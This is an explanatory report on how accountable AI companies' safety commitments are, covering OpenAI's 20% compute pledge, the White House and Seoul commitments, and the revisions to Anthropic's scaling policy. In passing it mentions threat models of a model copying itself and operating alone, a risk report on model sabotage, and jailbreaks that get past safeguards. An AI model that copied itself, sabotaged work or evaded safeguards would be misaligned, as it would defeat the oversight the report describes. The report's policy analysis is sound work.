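# What makes an AI safety commitment accountable: evidence, reversibility and named responsibility

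## What makes a safety promise accountable

A safety commitment is a public statement by an AI developer that it will or will not do something in order to limit harm from its models. Companies have made many of them since 2023. In July of that year, OpenAI and other leading developers made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and another White House accord followed in September 2026. Developers have also published policies on when they will test or delay a model, and have promised computing power for safety research and access for outside evaluators. Most of these promises are voluntary, and outsiders usually have to take a company's word on whether it kept them.

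Governments and armies had this problem long before AI companies did, and most of the ideas that help with it come from economics, game theory and public administration.

### Why people doubt sincere promises

A promise can be sincere when it is made and still be a poor guide to what its maker will do. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account of this problem, which they called time inconsistency. It arises when the best plan today stops being the best plan once other people have acted on it. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once there are houses, however, paying for defences is better than letting them flood, and builders who foresee this build anyway. An AI developer that promises in spring to hold a model back until its safeguards work is in a similar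 position by autumn if a rival has launched something as good and each week of delay loses customers, though its managers may care about safety as much as they did in spring. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe its maker will keep even when doing so hurts the maker's interests.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it costs the sender nothing, true or false. A costly signal is an act that a sincere party can afford and an insincere one would find too expensive. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from late November 2026, contains some of each. The company would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control to it. Any company could write that sentence. OpenAI also reports that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive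 cost", which is better evidence. How much better depends on the reason for the pause. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), relaying the news site TechCrunch, connects it with a series of security incidents, and a company that has to repair its containment will pause whatever it thinks about superintelligence. (Anthropic, the maker of Claude, told TechCrunch that its own six-week delay in training new models had nothing to do with incidents.)

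A company can also make a promise more accountable by limiting its own options. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party can gain by doing this. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable, because it can no longer retreat. OpenAI did something milder in October 2025. To restructure, it signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that required the nonprofit foundation controlling the company to add, within a year, a director who does not also sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI Report Card, a website run by critics of the company, records that the foundation appointed Paul Christiano on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The critics are unimpressed, but they could check whether the foundation had complied because the term specified a number and a date and was agreed with a state official.

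### An actor, a forum and three tests

Credibility concerns what people expect before a promise falls due, while accountability also covers what happens afterwards. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament, regulator or board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a company cannot be accountable in general or to itself, because accountability requires another party.

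Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, splits Bovens's definition into three conditions (information, debate and judgment) and grades several AI governance arrangements on them. The US Food and Drug Administration scores well as a regulator of medical devices that use AI. It sees evidence before a device goes on sale, its advisory committees and Congress provide the debate, and it can order a recall. Rost stresses that these are one analyst's grades. A single member of Congress is a weaker forum. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about several cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models, and OpenAI replied on August 31. On September 2 Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (US House of Representatives, 2026). The exchange provided some debate,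 but Casar had incomplete information and his letter could not impose a penalty.

Whether a company's safety promise is accountable depends on three tests, which are evidence, reversibility and named responsibility. No published standard combines them in this form. Writers on AI policy tend to state them separately, so this report groups them for convenience.

**Evidence.** An accountable promise needs evidence that would show whether the company kept it, and people outside the company must be able to see that evidence. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report with 59 authors from universities, research institutes and companies, was an early statement of this test in AI. It observed that AI organisations had published many ethical principles, but that these were not binding and outsiders could not easily tell whether developers followed them. It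 compared this with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. The report called for developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. It proposed producing this evidence through methods such as outside audits, logs of how a system was built and run, and better measurement of computing power.

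An accountable promise must first be falsifiable, meaning that someone could show it was broken, and many promises are not. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to causes that include health research and softening the social effects of AI, but gave no time frame. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). The smaller promise is more accountable because someone can add up the grants in the spring of 2027, while the $25 billion commitment has no deadline to check it against.

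An accountable promise names the person or office responsible for keeping it, and whom they answer to. Whoever is named must have authority over the thing promised. A head of research who cannot allocate chips, for example, is the wrong person to answer for a promise of chips. Naming an office is usually safer than naming an individual, since individuals leave.

**Reversibility.** This test has two senses, and they pull in opposite directions.

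The decision that a promise governs should be easy to undo. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a company can take it off its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall open weights, the model parameters that some developers publish for anyone to download and run. When a mistake would be permanent, there is more reason to wait before acting and to want a firm promise about how the company will decide.

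A safety promise should be hard to withdraw without anybody noticing. Companies can change or revoke most safety commitments on their own authority. They need some freedom to do this because knowledge of AI risk changes quickly, and a rule from 2023 that nobody could amend would by now be protecting people from the wrong things. It becomes a problem when a company weakens a promise without saying so.

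A case from autumn 2026 may be an example. On September 12 Altman pledged that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, giving them access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but observed that the agreements fall short of the September pledge. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which may well be true, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The pilot could still grow into what Altman described. If it doesn't, OpenAI will have done less than he pledged without ever announcing a change.

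### The pledge of 20% of compute

The best-known promise that fails on all three counts is older. On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment*, led by its cofounder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find, within four years, ways to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort. Compute is computing power, which for AI mostly means time on specialised chips, and every team in an AI company competes for it.

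By the standards of the time this was a specific promise, with a percentage and a period. It was also a recruitment notice that ended by asking machine learning researchers to apply. The promise therefore had the structure Kydland and Prescott described. OpenAI gained applicants and goodwill in 2023, but it would have to provide the chips over the following four years, when it could use them to train or run products instead.

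OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", an amount fixed in July 2023. It did not publish that amount or explain whether "secured" covered only working chips or also capacity under contract for later delivery. Accounts of the pledge soon dropped the words "to date", which had limited it to that fixed amount. The South China Morning Post described it as 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all the compute the company would have. Altman himself later wrote of "20% of the computing resources", without a date.

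The promise covered four years but set no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, cites a source who said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth.

These readings differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its capacity doubled every year after that.

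| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year, then the rest in year 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |
| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% of all the compute OpenAI has | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |

The most generous reading of the promise would give the work fifteen times as much as the least generous. If the promise lets the company leave most of its contribution until the end, the company could give the work almost nothing for three years and still fully comply.

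Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept its promise. Inside, the company set compute budgets quarterly, and employees could see what their own team got. But they had reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of people who left and then criticised it. Altman said that the company had never used the clause and was rewriting the paperwork.

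The announcement named Sutskever and Leike as leaders of the research that would receive the compute, but OpenAI named nobody responsible for delivering it.

In May 2024 both men resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Kahn then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that its compute had never come close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team drew on the ordinary quarterly budget, and leadership routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budget rounds. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. The public commitment had come to depend on Sutskever's standing in the company. According to the sources, he was the only member of the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and he played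 no part in directing the team after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. But the sources agreed that the team was short of compute, and Leike had written publicly when he left that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". One source thought the shortage went back to the team's first days, while the others thought it worsened after November. It seems safe to conclude that the team did not get what its members and most readers of the announcement thought OpenAI had promised.

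It is harder to settle whether OpenAI broke the promise. Two months after the Fortune story, five senators sent Altman a letter, published on the website of the US Senate (2024). They asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and by what steps, and if it would not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years. He gave the senators no amount or schedule. In a post the next day, which NDTV reproduced, Altman described the pledge as covering "safety efforts across the entire company".

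Altman introduced the new version of the promise with the words "as we said last july", but its purpose is wider than the one OpenAI announced in 2023. OpenAI had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and had described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. OpenAI has a partial defence, because the same announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. But those teams were to contribute to work on superintelligence, while the new version covers safety work of any kind, so more of the company's ordinary spending counts towards the 20%.

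The four-year period ends in July 2027. If OpenAI promised a fifth of its 2023 stock of compute for any safety work at any time in that period, it may already have kept the promise, perhaps without trying, and nobody outside the company could tell.

### The same pledge, rewritten

A version that passes the three tests does not need to be more generous. It could keep the 20%, the 2023 base and the four years, and read like this:

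> An outside auditor has confirmed how much computing capacity OpenAI had secured as of July 5, 2023, measured in chip-hours for each type of chip and including capacity under contract. By July 5, 2027, OpenAI will spend 20% of that capacity on research into aligning systems much more capable than people, with at least 1% spent in every quarter. Safety work on current products does not count. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the auditor will publish the percentage delivered, based on logs of which team used which chips. The chief technology officer is responsible for delivery. After any quarter that falls short, the alignment teams will get priority for chips until OpenAI has made up the difference, and the chief technology officer will explain the shortfall in writing to the board's safety committee, which will publish the explanation and its own response. OpenAI may change this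 commitment only after 90 days' public notice, with reasons. It will keep the earlier text online and will still owe any compute it owed before the change.

The first two paragraphs deal with evidence. OpenAI had a fair reason not to publish its total capacity, which rivals would like to know, so the auditor sees the total and publishes only the percentage. Measuring compute is harder than it looks. In a 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues wrote that there was no standard way to report compute use, even for developers who wanted to make a checkable claim. They also explained that counting operations misleads because chips work at different levels of numerical precision, so one operation can need far more hardware than another. Brundage and colleagues recommended that at least one AI laboratory account for a single project's compute in great detail as a trial. Two of the five lead authors,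 Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, were at OpenAI when the report came out, three years before the pledge. Counting chip-hours by type of chip is crude, but it would have been accurate enough to tell 20% from 2%.

The quarterly minimum addresses reversibility in the first sense. A team that goes without chips for one quarter can catch up. A three-year shortage is harder to reverse, because researchers leave and more capable models arrive in the meantime, and extra computing in the fourth year can't undo either. The notice period addresses the second sense. OpenAI could still have widened the pledge to all safety work in 2024, but it would have had to announce the change and give a reason.

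Naming the chief technology officer assigns the duty to an office with power over chips and makes that office answerable to a board committee. The committee is the weakest part of the rewrite because it sits inside the company and can be reluctant to embarrass the executives it works with. A contract or a regulator would be stronger. Brundage and colleagues mention legal commitments that change what a company's directors owe and to whom. Like Schelling's burnt bridge, these make it harder to retreat.

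### Accountable is not the same as safe

A promise can pass every test and still be too weak to keep anyone safe. On the invented numbers above, OpenAI would have had 1,500 units of compute over the four years, and the rewritten pledge would deliver 20 of them, or 1.3%. An auditor could confirm each quarter that the company was keeping its word while the research fell further behind the systems it was meant to control. OpenAI Report Card makes the same complaint about the memorandum with California. The foundation met the term on time, but nine of its eleven directors also sit on the for-profit board.

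Companies can also sincerely make and keep promises that nobody outside can verify. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that not all important claims can be verified, and that verification without government oversight would not be enough to make AI development responsible. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 may have been as costly as the company reports, and made for the reasons it gives. A promise that fails the evidence test may still be true, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept it, so companies get little credit for bearing the expense of a promise and little blame for avoiding it.

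## The case for conditional promises that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's compute pledge applied however its models turned out, but the main promises in companies' safety policies since then have mostly been conditional. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay the work if they aren't ready. The level of ability that triggers the promise is called its capability threshold.

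Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of conditional promises in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He argued for it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He wanted companies to write these promises for themselves first and governments to enforce them later. Peter Wildeford took much the same position in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay he wrote at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

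### Why companies might write the rules first

When the first if-then policies appeared in late 2023, there was hardly any science on how to tell whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or how good the safeguards would have to be if it could. The companies were well placed to find out because they had the models first and employed researchers who knew how to get a model to perform at its best, which a fair test requires. A regulator writing detailed rules at that point would have been guessing. Wildeford gives the American National Environmental Policy Act as an example of the harm a badly designed rule can do. Reviews under the act sometimes take more than four years and have delayed clean energy projects. A company that picks a useless test can replace it much sooner than a government can change a law.

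Conditional promises also have a political advantage. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who don't expect them at all can support the same promise, because they disagree only about when, or whether, it will take effect. Karnofsky pointed out that the sceptics would expect the promise to require little beyond running the tests.

This agreement may not last once models get near the threshold. In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that even the best models did not seem close to coaching a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI later described versions of its models without safeguards as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When models are that close, the two camps have to agree on what the test results mean, and the company has a financial stake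 in the answer.

A threshold also helps a company plan. If managers expect a model to cross it in two years, they know when security has to be ready and can hire for it. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as reporting that its security and testing teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. That is the company's own account, but it describes a real cost. Leike's team at OpenAI had no similar threshold to cite when it asked for chips.

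Karnofsky's larger hope was that companies would try out practices, standards bodies and auditors would build on what worked, and regulators could then make it compulsory, perhaps in as little as two years. Wildeford compares this with early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations and federal rules later built on them. Courts may act before legislators do, because in negligence cases they often look at what comparable companies do. Once most developers take a precaution voluntarily, the rest run a legal risk by skipping it.

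The record in American states partly supports the theory that voluntary practice teaches lawmakers what is workable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that modest laws mirroring industry practice had passed while the most demanding bills had failed. This pattern fits equally well with the explanation that companies fight any bill that would make them change what they do.

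### Inside an if-then commitment

Anthropic (2023) published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI safety levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic rated its existing models level 2 and defined level 3 in advance.

The threshold came first. A model would reach level 3 if access to it would "substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm", compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks. By a catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (A model could also reach level 3 by showing early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone.)

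Anthropic committed to testing a model each time its effective compute had grown fourfold, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is a measure of training compute that also counts gains from better methods. Because a model could become dangerous between two tests, Anthropic designed them to give an early warning, aiming for a sixfold safety margin. If the danger begins at 600 units of effective compute, the warning point is 100. A test at 99 units finds nothing, but the next one, at 396, is past the warning point and still short of 600, so Anthropic can stop there. Because six is larger than four, this always works if the warning point is in the right place. Anthropic could not be sure that it was, and acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do.

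Anthropic then listed the safeguards a level 3 model would need. Before training one, it would make its security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model's weights, and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It would deploy the model only if world-class experts, after spending many dozens of hours on each dangerous topic, could not get seriously useful help from it.

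If a test gave a warning and the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the warning was real, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, calls the commitment to pause or delay perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This partly solves the problem of time inconsistency, since a company with money set aside has less reason to break its word.

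Even so, Anthropic would judge every step itself, including whether an increase in risk was substantial and whether a warning was a false alarm. After a false alarm, it could write new tests, update the policy and continue training.

Karnofsky's example has a more precise threshold. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, no relevant expertise, perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. However, better wording doesn't make this much easier to measure. The ideal experiment would have some novices try to build a weapon with the model's help and others without it, but nobody can responsibly run it. Testers instead use substitutes, such as laboratory work on a harmless stand-in or, more often, questions about biology and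 chemistry. A model that fails easy questions is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may still be useless to a terrorist, because answering questions is easier than building a weapon. Tests based on questions therefore become less informative as models approach the threshold.

Anthropic's policy did well on named responsibility. A Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board every quarter, noting any deficiencies. The policy also did fairly well on changes to the promise. The board had to approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, and the company had to publish them before they took effect. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe with AI, when Anthropic might loosen the rules substantially. Anthropic could still revoke the promise,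 and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the earlier text in February of that year. The earlier policy was weaker on evidence, because Anthropic would publish test results "where possible" and the quarterly reports went to its own governing bodies.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Two months before Anthropic's policy, seven companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to

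- test their models by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect unreleased model weights
- reward outsiders who report weaknesses
- help users recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

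None of these was an if-then commitment. None required a company to act when a model reached a particular capability, and no company promised to hold a model back if the red-teaming went badly.

The wording was vague. Companies would "work toward information sharing" and "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to think what would break either promise. In the July text, which OpenAI published, promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excluded every model already on the market and any new one that only matched the leader. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. This suited the new signatories better, since several of them might never have built anything beyond the frontier. But a company could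 still release a model slightly weaker than its best without the promises applying.

The White House commitments do poorly on evidence, reversibility and named responsibility. The promise to publish reports produced some evidence, but the White House set up no way to check the other promises. The companies said they "intend" the commitments to last until regulations cover substantially the same issues, but did not promise to announce a change of mind. They promised to guard against unauthorised release of model weights, which nobody can reverse, but had no rule for when a deliberate release would be too dangerous. No company had to name a person or office responsible for meeting the commitments.

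### How the signatories did

A year later, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done (*AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, 2024). Their answers described more red-teaming and watermarking but little that outsiders could verify. Brandie Nonnecke of the University of California, Berkeley, said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wondered whether they would have taken the same measures anyway.

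In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Bommasani and a fourth co-author (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on each. They used only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and they disagreed on 117 before discussing them. They attributed much of this to ambiguous wording, so the disagreement is evidence that the promises were vague.

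The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92.2%. But half of them passed without doing anything because they made no audio or image models. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment. The companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 22.9%, because it gives Palantir a zero in the text and full marks in a table. In either case, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero.

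All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also helps market the models. But only Google and Inflection published enough to show that they empowered their trust and safety teams.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, and companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company with excellent security that it doesn't discuss publicly would score the same as one with no security. Some of that secrecy is reasonable, so the scores for securing model weights probably understate what companies do. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

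The researchers also could not compare what the signatories did with what they would have done without the commitments. The July 2023 group scored 69.0% on average and the September group 44.6%, though both had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments better. If so, a company may have scored highly because it chose promises that fit what it was already doing.

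### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next agreement was closer to Karnofsky's model. On May 21, 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government had negotiated with South Korea. Nine had also signed at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

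Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, by the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless "adequately mitigated", and explain how the company would stay below them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would, "in the extreme", not develop or deploy the model at all. This is an if-then commitment, with delay or cancellation as the consequence. But the companies would choose their own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and decide for themselves which mitigations were adequate.

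Unlike most of the White House promises, the promise to publish a framework had a deadline, and anyone could check whether a company had kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. Six signatories have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Including these two, eight of the twenty signatories fell short on the easiest part of the agreement, which set no penalty for doing so. Evidence about the other commitments is harder to get, because companies promised to be open about how they carried them out unless this would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company judges for itself whether it would.

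The Seoul text required companies to assign roles and responsibilities internally, but not to tell the public who held them. Few companies have volunteered much of this information. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* on whether they provide for an executive in charge of risk. The median score was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail.

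The Seoul commitments improved on the White House commitments on reversibility. They covered development as well as release, so a company would have to act before a dangerous model existed for someone to steal. The signatories also promised to explain publicly how and why their approaches changed, but they have done so unevenly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of the companies' frameworks and compared the changes with the companies' announcements. The announcements omitted 64% of the material changes, or 30% if mentioning the general topic counts as disclosure. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, though that share may be a little high because Zhu counted a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened. xAI, a Seoul signatory, published four revisions without saying what had changed,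 which seems inconsistent with what it agreed to.

### What the published frameworks share

In September 2026, Zhu still counted twelve companies with a framework. METR's latest survey, from December 2025, compares the frameworks' contents.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
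| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that aim to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |

Seven of the twelve frameworks, those of Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have a threshold, a testing schedule, safeguards and a halt to deployment, which together make a complete if-then commitment. All but Amazon's also include conditions for halting development. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its rapid adoption is the best evidence that companies will make such promises without a law requiring them.

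METR recorded whether each element was present, however, and a framework can include an element while committing the company to very little. For example, the passage METR quotes from xAI describes thresholds the company "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on strength and detail, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the researchers assessed documents rather than conduct. But they found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as serious as pausing development, and a company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

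A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI can fairly say that it broke no promise, since the earlier version was only a draft, but a company that sets its own thresholds can also move them when a model gets close.

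### When a rival makes no such promise

Neither advocate thinks companies will keep burdensome promises indefinitely if competitors don't. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which all developers would be better off if everyone were careful, but each gains by hurrying, whatever the others do. His example is Google, which announced after staff protests in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance, then withdrew the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. He also doubts that the aviation precedent will hold, because aviation had decades to learn from its accidents, while AI is moving faster and its worst accidents might leave no second chance. Karnofsky likewise says that voluntary commitments will not, in the long run, stop companies from racing towards large profits.

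Karnofsky's interim answer is an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a developer that doesn't follow the same rules is close to building more capable models. Few people would believe a company that promised to hold back while a reckless competitor overtook it, so a promise that states when it stops applying may be more credible than an unconditional one.

But the company invoking the clause would have to judge how close its rival was, usually without seeing the rival's unreleased models, and it would have a strong incentive to conclude that the rival was close. Once it stopped complying, the next company could point to it as a developer that didn't follow the rules and invoke its own clause. So a single strong competitor that never signed anything could release all the others from their promises.

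## The case for public goals and candid reports over fixed promises

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models too dangerous for its safeguards. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, and promises to delay its work only in two situations that depend on its competitors. Karnofsky, who had argued for if-then commitments in 2024, led the rewrite as an Anthropic employee.

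He and the company think an honest account of what a developer is doing is worth more than a promise it would break under pressure. Critics answer that if a company drops a promise once it starts to limit what the company can do, the company never really made one.

### Nine versions in three years

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First if-then policy, with the promise to pause |
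| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Looser rules on how and when to test; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrower security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
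| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised threshold for automated research; new rules on who sees unredacted reports |

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it disclosed four lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced the tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, though on one reading the policy required an update. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had made its models much less safe, which is surely true of the three-day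 delay.

The company then relaxed two of the rules it had failed to meet. It doubled the longest interval between tests to six months, because the shorter cycle had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure one with confidence. Both reasons are decent, but the margin had guaranteed, at least on paper, that a test would catch a model before it became dangerous. Anthropic replaced it with "informal estimates" of how much better a model might get.

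Anthropic announced these changes, but not always everywhere a reader might look. Its web page on the policy's history describes version 2.1 as minor clarifications. The changelog inside the policy adds that the company had dropped its commitment to define tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

Version 2.2 is more awkward because it narrowed a security standard in the month the standard came due. In May 2025, Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards to a model and amended a footnote on whom the security had to stop. The old footnote had excused the company only from stopping highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excused it from stopping any sophisticated insider and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. That was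 more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and few employees could have stolen a model anyway. This reasoning may be sound, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the old standard.

By early 2026 another threshold was close, the one for automating AI research. On February 10 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

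Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) began by restating "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends the most demanding measures to the whole industry, and the company says it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

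Anthropic's main argument is that AI safety is a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that stops while others continue may make things worse. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful company could no longer study the most capable models or influence how others build them. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

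Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe and each of its two rivals has a 2% chance, for a total of about 5%. If the careful developer pauses, the total falls to about 4%. The pause backfires only if losing that developer's example and research raises each rival's risk above 2.5%, a quarter higher than before. But if the careful developer's own risk is only 0.2%, the pause backfires once the rivals' risk rises by more than a twentieth. So the safer a company believes its own models are, the less reason it has to pause, and the company makes that estimate itself.

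Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other companies. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewritten policy, points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Some companies later added filters against biological misuse that resemble Anthropic's. But the policy that other companies imitated included a promise to pause.

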